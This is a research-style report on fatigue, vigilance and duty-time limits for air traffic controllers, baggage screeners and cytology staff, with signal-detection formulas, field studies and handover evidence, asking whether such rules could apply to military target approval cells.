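# Duty-time limits, position rotation and caps on cases for safety-critical reviewers, and whether they could govern target approval

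## What wears a reviewer down, and what a target approval cell does

A duty limit is a rule that stops people from working too long, too late or too fast at a job where a wrong decision can kill. Many aviation authorities require air traffic controllers to take a break from the radar screen after a set time. US federal rules cap the number of slides that laboratory staff may examine for cancer cells in one day. Every US military service already regulates its pilots' duty day, flying hours and rest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of Sleep and Fatigue in Military Aviation* (2025).

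Like the controllers and the screeners, the staff who approve targets for attack judge cases one after another, and a missed or wrong call can cost lives. This report calls all three groups reviewers. Target approval staff check each proposal and say yes or no, and in a large campaign they can receive hundreds a day, many of them from software. Whether a rule could govern their hours, breaks or caseload in the same way depends on what makes reviewers judge worse and on what target approval staff do all day.

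### Four causes, four remedies

At least four different things make a reviewer perform worse, and a limit that addresses one may do nothing about the others. People usually call all of them tiredness, which is too imprecise for writing a rule.

Time on the task is the cause psychologists have studied longest. People who watch for something rare detect it less often, or respond to it more slowly, as the watch goes on. N. H. Mackworth first measured this vigilance decrement systematically in the laboratory in 1948, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews its later history. It can appear even in someone who is well rested and working mid-morning. The limits that address it restrict time at position, which is how long a reviewer has spent at one workstation or task since the last break or change. A rule can require a break, or it can require rotation, which moves the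 reviewer to a different position without stopping work.

Rest breaks do not make up for lost sleep. *Hemispheric efficiency during the day* describes how pressure to sleep builds while a person is awake, and how alertness and thinking suffer as it builds. Sleep relieves that pressure, so a reviewer who slept four hours can take every prescribed break and still judge badly. The relevant limits are a maximum duty period (the time from reporting for work to release from it, breaks included) and a minimum rest period between duties. Relying on reviewers to judge their own fitness is risky, because people who sleep too little for several days also become worse at noticing how impaired they are.

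The body clock's alerting signal peaks in the early evening and is lowest in the early morning, whether or not the person has slept. It combines with sleep pressure to affect day and night workers differently. According to *Working around the Clock*, day workers tend to hold a stable, near-optimal level of alertness through the shift, while night workers typically decline steadily until morning. A limit on shift length addresses this cause of fatigue only if it varies with the time of day, for instance by allowing a shorter duty period at night or fewer night shifts in a row. The body clock also affects rest, since twelve hours off starting at eight in the morning yield less sleep than twelve hours off starting at eight in the evening.

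Even a rested reviewer at the best hour of the day will miss things if each case needs five minutes and gets thirty seconds. A case cap limits how many cases one reviewer may judge in a session, shift or day, while a minimum review time sets how long must pass before the reviewer may decide each case. A cap of 80 cases in an eight-hour shift allows an average of six minutes each, but a reviewer could still spend one minute on each and finish in an hour and twenty minutes. A six-minute minimum would prevent that, but it would still let the reviewer work all eight hours without a pause.

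The remedies can also work against each other. A reviewer with 120 cases to clear in eight hours has four minutes for each. Adding three half-hour breaks without cutting the caseload reduces that to three and a quarter minutes, which relieves one cause of strain but worsens another.

### Missing more, for two different reasons

A tired reviewer may start to miss things because of a change in sensitivity or a change in decision threshold. Signal detection theory, the standard psychological account of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, separates the two. The evidence in true and false cases overlaps, so a few harmless cases look alarming and a few dangerous ones look innocent. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells the two kinds of case apart, and the decision threshold is how much evidence he or she requires before saying yes.

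Take a baggage screener who looks at 100 X-ray images, ten of which show a weapon. The figures are invented.

| | Rested | Tired: lower sensitivity | Tired: higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons caught (of 10) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Weapons missed (of 10) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless bags stopped (of 90) | 9 | 22 | 3 |
| Right calls (of 100) | 89 | 74 | 93 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 0.95 | 2.09 |
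| Threshold, c | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

Misses double from two to four in both tired columns. In the middle column the screener has become worse at telling weapons from hairdryers, and stops more than twice as many harmless bags. In the last column the screener sees about as well as ever (the small drop in d′ arises only because bags come in whole numbers) but has become reluctant to call anything a weapon. The overall score is misleading, because the screener with the raised threshold makes more right calls than the rested one. This happens because nine bags in ten are harmless, so saying no more often increases the number of right calls even though more weapons get through.

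The last two rows come from two formulas, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, are a standard reference:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the hit rate, the share of true cases the reviewer says yes to, and FA is the false alarm rate, the share of false cases the reviewer says yes to. The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The rested screener therefore has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. A c of zero means the threshold is midway between the true and the false cases, and a positive c means the reviewer demands more evidence before saying yes.

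Counting only misses cannot distinguish a rising threshold from a loss of sensitivity, a problem that Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, find in much of the research on vigilance. Psychologists have argued since the early 1960s over which of the two explains the vigilance decrement. Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a rising threshold, while J. Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate draw attention to another candidate, the lapse, in which the observer looks away, daydreams or dozes and reports nothing for a while. Hits and false alarms then fall together, so a run of lapses is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two. In many laboratory tasks, false alarms are also close to zero from the start. A rising threshold then has no room to push them lower, and the formulas register a loss of sensitivity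 that may not have happened. Klein and Feltmate do not expect a single explanation to account for the decrement.

The dispute matters to anyone drafting limits. Breaks are a sensible answer to lapses, and to fading sensitivity if a pause restores it. But a reviewer's threshold also shifts for reasons unrelated to the length of the watch. Skinner and Giesbrecht list the share of true cases, the instructions and the rewards among them. An employer who reprimands every false alarm can therefore produce the pattern in the table's last column in fully alert staff, and limits on hours won't correct it.

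### From nomination to approval

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) describes military targeting as working out which effects a commander needs and matching military means to targets that would produce them. It runs in a cycle from objectives through planning and attack to an assessment of the result, which informs the next round. The middle of the cycle, where staff check proposed targets and somebody approves them, resembles a screener's work. Armed forces divide this work among different staffs under different names, so "target approval cell" here means the people who check proposed targets and approve, reject or return them.

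A nomination is a proposal, from an analyst or from software, to attack a particular object or person. The cell has to confirm that the target is what the nomination claims and is still there. Intercepted signals may not be enough, because direction-finding loses accuracy at long range and an enemy can transmit false signals, so staff may have to ask for a drone or a satellite to look. The cell also has to check the proposed attack against law and policy. The law of armed conflict forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, rules of engagement add conditions on the use of force, and each campaign keeps lists of places that its forces may not strike or may strike only with restrictions. Staff must then quantify the expected harm to civilians and reduce the risk where they can. According to Tollast and colleagues, someone with the authority to do so must accept the risk that remains.

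Targeting slides by Van Hoofstat (2017) include a specimen entry of the kind a reviewer receives. It lists a target number, a short description (a headquarters), the weapon (a Mk-82 bomb), the desired effect ("neutralize") and the types of intelligence behind the nomination (human sources and intercepted signals). The stated reason for the attack is to weaken the enemy's command and so protect civilians in Tripoli. The collateral damage level is 5, the point on the scale at which staff estimate casualties, and the figures beside it are "D:250, N:12", evidently 250 by day and 12 by night. The entry restricts the attack to night.

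A reader can get through all that in half a minute. Checking whether the building is still a headquarters, or whether the night figure of 12 is sound, takes far longer, and the entry looks the same whether or not anyone has checked.

Final approval does not always rest with the same person. Ministers and senior officials keep some very sensitive decisions for themselves, and commanders hold or delegate the rest. Tollast and colleagues expect that in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, most approvals would have to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders. This complicates any comparison with a screening laboratory, where the rule usually covers the person who looks at the slide. A limit on an analyst's shift would not cover the commander who approves the target.

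### Deliberate and dynamic targets

How much time a reviewer has depends largely on the type of target. In deliberate targeting, staff identify and locate the target during planning, often days or weeks ahead, and prepare most fully. Large, sensitive or complex targets are usually handled this way. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, which planners may have known about but could not locate, or which emerge during other operations or within 24 hours of the attack. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), gives planned action against an enemy's air defences as an example of deliberate targeting and the immediate suppression of enemy artillery as an example of dynamic targeting. Either type may include time-sensitive targets, which are open to attack only briefly and for which a commander may accept more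 risk.

The four causes probably affect deliberate and dynamic targeting unequally. Many people handle a deliberate target over several days, so an extra hour of checking adds little delay, and the likelier dangers are short sleep and night work in a round-the-clock headquarters. Dynamic targeting leaves less time per case, sometimes only minutes. It may also combine long quiet stretches at a screen with sudden bursts of decisions, which would expose the same person to the vigilance decrement and then to haste. All of this is inferred from how the work is organized, since researchers have published very little on fatigue or error inside targeting staffs.

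### When software makes the nomination

Until recently, large staffs collected, transferred and updated targeting data across many separate systems. Platforms such as Ukraine's Avengers and the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir supplies to the United States and NATO, bring the data and much of the workflow into one place. Israel's forces use databases with AI functions to "bank" thousands of targets before a conflict and keep them up to date. Britain's planned Digital Targeting Web is meant to go further and match both sensors and weapons to targets automatically. A nomination could then reach the reviewer with a location, an identity and a proposed weapon already filled in, much like Van Hoofstat's specimen, but fewer people would have handled it and had a chance to notice something odd. Tollast and colleagues found little detailed public data on whether the checks in recent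 campaigns were sufficient.

A reviewer in that position has to detect bad nominations, which are the minority if the software is any good. A "yes" in the table now means "something is wrong here". If the bags were nominations, ten of them flawed, the rested reviewer would let two flawed ones through and object 17 times in all. The reviewer with the raised threshold would let four through and object only nine times, but would be right more often overall. Laboratory psychologists would call this reviewer conservative, although the effect is that more wrong targets get approved. A headquarters that measured its staff by throughput would have good reason to be pleased with this reviewer. To find out whether a cell had drifted this way or had lost sensitivity, an armed force would have to know which nominations were sound, most simply by mixing in some to which it already had the answer.

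## Limits on unbroken time at the screen: air traffic controllers and baggage screeners

Air traffic controllers and baggage screeners both work under limits on time at position, which address the vigilance decrement more directly than other kinds of limit. US controllers normally work no more than two hours before a break. Baggage screeners view X-ray images for up to 20 minutes at a stretch in the European Union and up to 30 in the United States. Anyone applying one of these figures to another job needs to know who set it, how binding it is and what evidence supports it.

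### The two-hour norm for American controllers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, governs its control rooms through a standing order, JO 7210.3. The order's paragraph on relief periods, in the FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities*, contains no two-hour limit. It requires supervisors to distribute breaks fairly and ensure they are of "reasonable duration". Another section of the order, in an undated copy from the FAA, describes a break as a "brief" rest without specifying its length, which suggests at least as much concern about breaks running long as about breaks coming late. The order's firm limit is on total time. A controller may work no more than ten operational hours in a shift, and any hours beyond that must be spent on other work.

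The two-hour limit comes from a labour contract. Under Article 33 of the agreement between the FAA and the controllers' union (NATCA, 2016), employees "should not be required" to perform operational duties for more than two consecutive hours without a break away from the operational area. If staff at a facility routinely exceed two hours, a regional union officer and an FAA manager must meet and draw up a plan. Breaks also depend on staffing and workload, and controllers can be recalled during them. The article gives controllers extra pay for a missed meal break but not for working a third consecutive hour.

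An earlier contract had stronger wording. It said employees "shall not be required" to go beyond two hours without a break unless operational requirements prevented one, and many controllers read this as a guarantee. During a dispute over a new contract, the FAA (2006) told Congress that the clause had led to "literally tens of thousands of grievances", many from people who had worked a few minutes over. The agency wanted the new contract to call two hours a "mutual goal" and acknowledge that controllers would sometimes exceed it. The union wanted to keep "shall not", with an exception for staffing and workload. The two-hour sentence in the 2016 text has no exception, but it uses "should" instead of "shall". On this point, the FAA argued to Congress about extra pay and flexibility, and did not discuss how well controllers work in their third hour.

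The contract gives least protection at night, when controllers most need breaks because of the body clock. Under Article 33, supervisors may restrict or omit breaks and rotation when necessary on shifts that fall mostly between 23:30 and 06:30. They should then compensate with breaks or quieter positions in the last two hours of the shift. Breaks on these shifts should also be longer than on others, "staffing and workload permitting".

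Britain has long had a firmer rule, the Scheme for the Regulation of Air Traffic Controllers' Hours. It allows two hours of operational duty, with at least 30 minutes of break during or after it. Quiet units may extend the duty to four hours if they lengthen the break in proportion. EU Regulation 2017/373 requires each air traffic control provider to set its own maximum time without a break and its own ratio of duty to breaks.

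### Naps, and the notice of August 2026

A short break does little for a controller who is short of sleep at four in the morning, and for years the FAA's rules discouraged naps, the obvious remedy. The FAA's *Relief Periods* (2012), which records a revision to the relevant paragraph of the order, shows that an older version forbade supervisors to let anyone sleep "while on duty". Later wording narrowed the ban to "any period duties are assigned". This left it unclear whether controllers could nap on a break, when they have no duties but can be called back to the screen at any moment.

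The FAA and NATCA's *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed on 19 July 2024, allowed controllers on midnight shifts to nap during an authorized recuperative break once they had received training material on being fully alert before returning to work. A joint working group was to draft a broader policy by the end of that year. The policy would set a minimum length for recuperative breaks on day, evening and midnight shifts, including time for controllers to recover from the grogginess that often follows a nap. It would allow naps on all three shifts, but only "staffing and workload permitting".

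How much that condition takes away depends on how many controllers are on shift. The FAA's order calls for at least two fully certified people on a midnight shift, if that many are available. If there are only two, one must work every open position alone while the other naps. The FAA partly addressed this in the 2024 agreement by committing to reduce traffic to match staffing when the agreement's provisions leave a shift short of staff. That commitment may matter more than the exact length of a break, because the agency accepted that it should respond to a shortage by cutting traffic rather than breaks.

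The FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026), a notice in effect from 6 August to 24 December 2026, carries out a small part of this. It amends two paragraphs of the order so that supervisors must not permit sleep "within operational areas where the control and separation of aircraft occurs". By implication, controllers may nap on a break elsewhere in the building. The two sides had agreed on this wording two years earlier. The amended paragraphs do not set a minimum length for a break, although the notice's background section mentions the agreement to develop one. The 2024 text said controllers were to obtain a "guaranteed rest duration", and the notice repeats most of that sentence but omits "guaranteed".

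### Twenty minutes in Europe, thirty in America

European law sets a much shorter limit for baggage screeners. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray "shall normally not" review images continuously for more than 20 minutes, and must then spend at least ten minutes away from the images. The same rule covers hold baggage and cargo. The word "normally" leaves room for exceptions, and the limit applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. The rule restricts only time spent viewing images, so a screener can spend the ten minutes searching bags by hand or telling passengers how to prepare their belongings (Buser, 2023, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*).

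In the United States, Transportation Security Administration officers work the X-ray for 30 minutes at a time, with about an hour between sessions, according to *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Although these sessions are longer than European ones, an American officer looks at images for only two hours in every six, while a European screener who takes the minimum time away from the screen can look at them for four.

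Neither figure has a clear origin. Speed and colleagues write that it is "unclear where this limit originated", and that people asked about the 30 minutes often point to laboratory research on vigilance. Buser says the European rule probably came from the same research, but her source is a personal communication from an airport security expert in 2019.

### Watching a dial and searching a bag

In Mackworth's 1948 experiment, Royal Air Force radar operators watched a hand move round a clock-like dial and had to notice its occasional jumps. According to Speed and colleagues, operators became more likely to miss jumps after 10 to 15 minutes and performed worst at around half an hour. Short breaks restored their performance. Buser writes that performance in such tasks usually starts to decline after 15 to 20 minutes. A regulator could easily arrive at a limit of 20 or 30 minutes from these findings.

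Mackworth's findings are hard to apply to baggage screeners because his observers could not look again. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 vigilance studies, by See and colleagues, included none in which the signal lasted longer than a second and a half, so observers who glanced away at the wrong moment missed it. A screener who drifts off for three seconds finds the same suitcase still on the screen and, even on a moving belt, can usually stop or reverse it, so the lapse causes a delay rather than a missed weapon. Screeners also have to give a verdict on every image, whereas observers in a classic vigilance task may sit for long periods with nothing to do. Bombs almost never turn up, but forbidden liquids do so often enough that screeners get regular practice in flagging bags.

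Field studies of inspection give mixed results. Aircraft inspectors who tested for hidden flaws with electrical probes, at their own pace, performed no differently over four hours. Observers who looked for noxious weeds from the air got worse over several hours. Speed and colleagues also cite Craig's observation, in a 1985 review, that inspectors in real jobs often look steadily for only 5 to 15 minutes at a time, probably because other tasks interrupt them. A screener gets small breaks that no regulation requires when stopping to call a colleague over or waiting for a passenger to collect a bag.

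How closely screening resembles watching the dial may depend on whether the belt stops. In ordinary American lanes, the officer stops it for every item. In PreCheck lanes, for passengers the authorities have already vetted or otherwise cleared, it runs continuously unless the officer wants a closer look. Speed and colleagues designed an experiment to compare the two. About 240 officers from six airports were to judge up to 1,000 images each, a tenth of them containing threats, for two hours without a break, while the researchers tracked accuracy in five-minute intervals. The 2015 paper describes the method but contains no results.

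The same distinction may apply to target approval, though this is an inference. A nomination in a queue stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, as the image of a suitcase does. A live drone feed on which someone may appear for a few seconds is closer to Mackworth's dial, and his findings probably apply to it more directly.

### Getting worse, or getting less willing to say yes

In classic vigilance tasks, people detect fewer targets over time, raise more false alarms and respond more slowly, a sign that they are getting worse at telling targets from non-targets. Psychologists have mostly explained this vigilance decrement in one of two ways. The underload account holds that monotony makes attention drift, while the resource account holds that sustained attention uses up a limited supply of mental effort.

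In a four-hour laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues (2007), which Buser reviews, screeners caught fewer threats in the fourth hour than in the first. They also raised fewer false alarms and answered faster, and their measured sensitivity did not fall. In 2020 Rubinstein proposed dynamic-allocation resource theory as an explanation, suggesting that screeners keep their sensitivity but save effort by deciding sooner and requiring stronger evidence before they report a threat.

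If Rubinstein is right, the case for a fixed break is weaker than it looks, because a rest may not lower the threshold again, particularly if the queue of bags is just as long when the screener returns.

### One hour without a break

*Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2019) tested the European rule. A 2020 article, *Why stop after 20 min?*, gives a fuller account, which Buser summarizes in her thesis. Seventy-one professional screeners each completed a simulated one-hour session twice, three to five weeks apart. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Half the images contained a gun, a knife or a bomb in one session, compared with one in eight in the other.

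Fast screeners see more bags than slow ones, which would have confounded the comparison. The researchers therefore moved everyone to a new block of 72 images every five minutes and scored only the first 24 in each block, which everyone had time to judge.

The groups with and without breaks showed no detectable difference in hits, false alarms, sensitivity or threshold. Sensitivity rose slightly between the first 20 minutes and the second, perhaps because people were warming up. Screeners became more willing to call a bag dangerous when half the bags were, and less willing when one in eight was, but their thresholds settled after the first 20 minutes. Buser takes this to mean that screeners had to experience the rate of threats before they adjusted to it, even though the researchers had told them what it was.

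The screeners who worked without a break reported more distress afterwards, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Buser acknowledges that this could affect performance in the long run, but a single hour is too short to test that.

The measure of sensitivity matters to these results. Buser and her colleagues found that the ordinary d′ came out higher when threats were rare. That would mean screeners became better at spotting weapons, and quicker, simply because there were fewer of them. They concluded that d′ was misleading here, because it assumes that the evidence varies equally among harmless bags and dangerous ones. They used an alternative that drops this assumption:

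dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(FA)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence among harmless bags divided by its spread among dangerous ones. When s is 1, the formula reduces to d′. The experiment gave an estimate of 0.65 for s, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.89, so the evidence varies more among dangerous bags.

The invented baggage screener who became reluctant to say yes had a d′ of 2.12 when rested and 2.09 afterwards, which looks like a change of threshold alone. With s at 0.65, the same counts give 1.99 and 1.71, so part of what looked like caution counts as lost sensitivity. A supervisor who used the wrong formula could send the wrong people on a break.

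The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence for scrapping the rule. First, it had limited data. With about 35 people in each group, a small benefit from breaks could have gone undetected, and if the threats were spread evenly through the test, each screener's hit rate for a 20-minute stretch of the low-threat session rested on only 12 dangerous bags. Second, one bag in eight was dangerous, which is still a far higher share than at any real checkpoint.

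### Four months at an airport

In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested longer screening sessions at an international airport. The screeners worked in a room beside the checkpoint, an arrangement called remote screening. It is one reason airports want longer sessions, because people lose time walking to and from the checkpoint every 20 minutes. The researchers randomly divided 50 screeners into two groups and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. Of these, 22 could screen for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they felt tired or could not concentrate, while 19 changed position after 20 minutes as usual.

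To measure detection, the researchers used threat image projection, software that inserts a fictional weapon or bomb into a small share of real bag images, typically 1 to 4 per cent, and records whether the screener catches it. This is the aviation version of mixing in cases to which the employer already knows the answer. In a separate analysis of four years of data from one airport, Buser found that screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more of the real objects that testers tried to smuggle through. Roughly 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for comparing groups. By the end of the four years it took about 200, because nearly all the screeners had become good at the test and their scores differed little. Screeners also scored higher on the projected threats than on the smuggled objects.

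The long-session group in the field study completed 1,170 sessions, judged about 250,000 images and met more than 6,000 projected threats. Their hit rate held steady over time when the load, measured in images per minute, was low or average. When the load was high it fell as the session went on. At every load they also decided faster and sent fewer bags for hand search as time passed, and these changes were slightly stronger at high load. Buser and colleagues read this as support for Rubinstein's theory, since screeners under pressure gained speed at the expense of detection. (In the thesis the coefficient for the combined effect of time and load on hit rate has a positive sign, which would point the other way. The text there and the article's abstract both describe a fall, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

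The evidence for a raised threshold is weaker in the field than in the laboratory. The researchers could count how many bags screeners rejected but not how many of those were harmless, so they could not calculate a false alarm rate or sensitivity. A drop in rejected bags could result from a rising threshold or from lapses in attention.

The analysis of hit rates used only the long-session group, and the 19 controls served mainly as a comparison on a stress questionnaire. The study therefore shows how detection changed within long sessions, but not whether people on long sessions caught as many threats as people on short ones. On the questionnaire, the long-session group reported no more distress than the controls and somewhat more engagement, possibly because they could choose when to stop.

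That freedom also affects the results. The average session lasted about 35 minutes, so there are fewer data towards the hour, and anyone still screening at minute 55 had chosen to continue. Fifteen members of the group were surveyed, and on average they put the ideal session at about 32 minutes and said it became hard to go on at about 39. Differences between individual screeners accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in whether they caught a threat, while time, load, time of day and the number of days since the study began together accounted for less than 2 per cent.

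An earlier field study suggests a similar effect of load. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed projected-threat data from another international airport, where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. The hit rate fell by two percentage points with time at the screen, but only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, or about one every 11 seconds. Like the later study, this one had no false alarm rate.

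### What the 20 minutes rests on

The 20-minute limit has some support from laboratory tasks with brief, unpredictable signals, in which detection often starts to fall at about that point. A regulator with little evidence on baggage screening also had reason to be careful, because a single miss can destroy an aircraft. The distress reported in the one-hour experiment is a further argument for breaks, though not for breaks at 20 minutes in particular.

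Published studies show no sign that screeners begin to fail at 20 minutes. They don't justify a full hour either, because the only people who screened for that long in the field were free to stop. Buser and colleagues recommend that regulators consider 30 or 40 minutes. The evidence for that is reasonably good at a moderate flow of bags but poor at a high flow, where Meuter and Lacherez found a decline within a 30-minute session. The European 20-minute limit accounts for flow only in that it lapses when the images stop coming, so it is the same for a screener who sees three bags a minute as for one who sees nine. Shortening sessions as the number of images per minute rises would fit the findings better, although neither field study tried this.

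## Rotation between positions and the cost of handing over

European baggage screeners can meet their 20-minute limit by rotating to another task, whereas the American controllers' contract calls for a real break. Rotation costs an employer much less because nobody sits idle, but it only works as a limit if changing tasks restores attention.

### One rotation at a checkpoint, one in a control room

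American checkpoint officers train for six duties, according to Speed and colleagues. An officer judges X-ray images for half an hour, marking some bags for a search and occasionally asking a colleague's opinion. Somebody else then takes over, and she spends about an hour on other duties before returning to the X-ray. The handover takes moments. Each bag is unrelated to the last, so she has almost nothing to pass on unless one is still under query. The drawback is training, since every officer has to be competent at all six duties. Speed and colleagues wrote the paper partly to help the agency decide whether officers should specialize instead, which would leave fewer people to rotate.

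Aircraft keep moving while one controller replaces another, and the incoming controller needs to know the history of each. American facilities must therefore have a checklist for the changeover, which *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) divides into four steps. The incoming controller first studies the position, then listens to a recorded verbal briefing from the outgoing controller, and then takes responsibility. Finally, the outgoing controller stays to check that all is well, usually for less than 30 seconds.

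According to AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard*, the incoming controller reads the displays showing weather, airport status and staffing before the verbal briefing. The briefing covers the weather again, any training in progress and all active traffic, and the outgoing controller may have to give it while still talking to pilots. For radar positions, the required topics include aircraft in holding patterns, aircraft cleared to depart but not yet airborne, aircraft already handed to the next sector but still in this one, and agreements made with other controllers. Most of these are still pending, and a newcomer could easily miss them on the screen.

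### Whether a change of task counts as rest

If the vigilance decrement comes from monotony, as the underload account holds, rotating to almost any other task should help. The resource account attributes it to a shortage of mental effort, in which case only an easier task should help, and a demanding one could leave the reviewer no better off.

Reviews of the research agree that time away from the main task relieves the vigilance decrement, but *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* treats the best way to structure that time as an open question. It cites a meta-analysis of five vigilance experiments that found no significant extra benefit from looking at pictures of nature. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) found that observers who rested partway through a vigil recovered more than those who switched to other work. This favours the resource account, though these were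 laboratory tasks and some real rotations may be more restful.

Flat results in workplace tests of rotation also need careful interpretation. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* notes that people who are slow from the outset, or are not trying hard, may show no decline over time. A group that rotates and a group that doesn't could then look equally steady.

In 2011, the American Society of Cytopathology's task force on automated screening issued recommendations for laboratory staff who examine cervical smears for abnormal cells. Elsheikh sets them out in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*. An eight-hour shift must include at least two paid 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch. Staff must stop microscope work completely during a break, and they may not work through it or fill it with data entry, quality checks or other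 kinds of specimen, because its purpose is "mental and muscular rest".

By that standard, the ten minutes that a European baggage screener spends searching bags would not count as a break. The task force called its recommendations evidence-based and had studies showing that most screeners' accuracy falls after about four hours. But it cited only a 1997 reference for its definition of a break and reported no comparison of rest with other duties. The definition is sensible, since data entry also tires the eyes and hands, but it is a professional judgement.

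### The first minutes after taking over

The FAA counts an operational error when a controller's action or inaction lets aircraft come closer than the rules allow. For decades, its figures showed these errors clustered early in a controller's time at position. Bailey and colleagues examined 1,965 errors from the FAA's en route centres, which handle traffic between airports, over the three years to June 2004. Investigators had listed the relief briefing as a cause in 455 of them. Of those, 95 happened in the first ten minutes at position, 69 in the second ten and 73 in the third, and the numbers fell after that.

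Only 37 of the 455 reports gave details of what had gone wrong with the briefing. Slightly more than half of these errors came in the first ten minutes. The two most common faults were an incomplete briefing and a newcomer who did not use the information in the briefing. In the first ten minutes, the newcomer's failure was recorded nine times and an incomplete briefing five times. In the next ten minutes, the counts were two and four. Bailey and colleagues attach some significance to this reversal, but the counts are too small to support a strong conclusion.

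The study's account of how a good briefing can fail is more useful. The outgoing controller has a plan, which may include turning a particular aircraft within the next ten minutes. The incoming controller has to understand that plan before changing it, but one who knows the sector well may skip this step, rely on a feel for how the traffic usually behaves, and never make the turn. A recording of the briefing would still show that the outgoing controller mentioned everything on the list. The study therefore concludes that a complete verbal briefing is necessary but not sufficient.

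Errors bunch soon after a handover partly because every controller who takes over a position works the first ten minutes, while far fewer are still there after 110. Bailey (2012), in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, corrected for this by dividing the errors in each ten-minute interval by the number of controllers signed on during it. The data covered six en route centres in 2006, with 1,397,206 time-on-position entries and 290 errors. Darby (2012) reports the results in *Four Degrees of Separation*. The raw count was highest in the first 30 minutes, as before, but the corrected risk was highest in the twelfth interval, the last ten minutes before the two-hour mark in the controllers' contract. It was 0.006 per cent then, against an average of 0.004 per cent per interval. The study still allowed for a period of vulnerability early on.

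The report gives the average risk of an error as four in 100,000 each time a controller signs on, but 290 errors in about 1.4 million entries is nearer 21 in 100,000. The lower figure looks like the risk in a single ten-minute interval. The late peak may also be based on very few errors. If one controller in ten was still at the position by then, 0.006 per cent would be about eight errors. The risk did not rise steadily towards that peak, since it was lowest, at 0.002 per cent, in the ninth and tenth intervals.

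### What a better handover can save

Hospitals provide a more direct measure of the effects of poor handovers, because doctors changed the handover and counted errors before and after. The I-PASS programme gave junior doctors in nine children's hospitals a fixed order for handing over each patient: severity of illness, a summary, a list of actions, what might go wrong and how to respond, and a repetition of the main points by the doctor taking over. It also included training and observation by senior staff.

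*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) covered 10,740 admissions. After the program began, medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The hospitals had no comparison group over the same months, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. However, harm that doctors could not have prevented stayed about level, so healthier or luckier patients are an unlikely explanation. If the programme caused the whole drop, the old way of handing over had led to nearly six errors per 100 admissions. That figure does not apply to a radar room or a target approval cell, but the fixed last step, in which the newcomer repeats the main points, addresses the problem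 Bailey and colleagues found of controllers not using what they had heard.

### Combining positions: the Washington collision

A facility can reduce handovers and staff by giving one person two positions. The National Academies expressed concern in *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) that short staffing leaves a single controller working a combined position when an assistant would have been prudent. In the 2024 fiscal year, 31 per cent of American air traffic facilities were more than 10 per cent below the FAA's staffing standard.

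On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. One controller was working both helicopter control and local control, which handles aircraft landing and taking off. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents, found that the tower was below its target staffing level but had enough people on duty that evening to work the positions separately if the supervisor had chosen to. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presents the board's analysis to Congress.

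Investigators could not establish why the positions had been combined earlier in the day. In June 2024 the tower had stopped requiring a record of the reason. Some controllers told investigators that combining the positions improved their awareness and saved them from coordinating with a colleague. Others valued having a second person watching and a less crowded frequency.

The traffic that evening shows how quickly a tolerable combined workload can become too much. Ten to fifteen minutes before the collision, with ten aircraft to handle, the controller felt "a little overwhelmed". He considered asking to split the positions, but then a helicopter left the area. About 90 seconds before the collision he had seven airplanes and five helicopters. If the positions had been split, a colleague would have handled the helicopters. The tower's procedures gave no guidance on when a controller should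 ask for relief. The assistant controller, who now had to monitor two frequencies, was writing down helicopter information when the conflict alert sounded.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) concludes that keeping the positions combined increased the controller's workload and reduced his awareness of the traffic, and that they should have been separate at the time. It finds only that, with separate controllers, the helicopter "might have received" a more timely and effective warning. The NTSB listed the high workload of the combined positions among the causes, along with the tower's lack of a process for assessing risk as it changed, heavy reliance on pilots to keep clear of each other by sight, and the helicopter crew's failure to do so.

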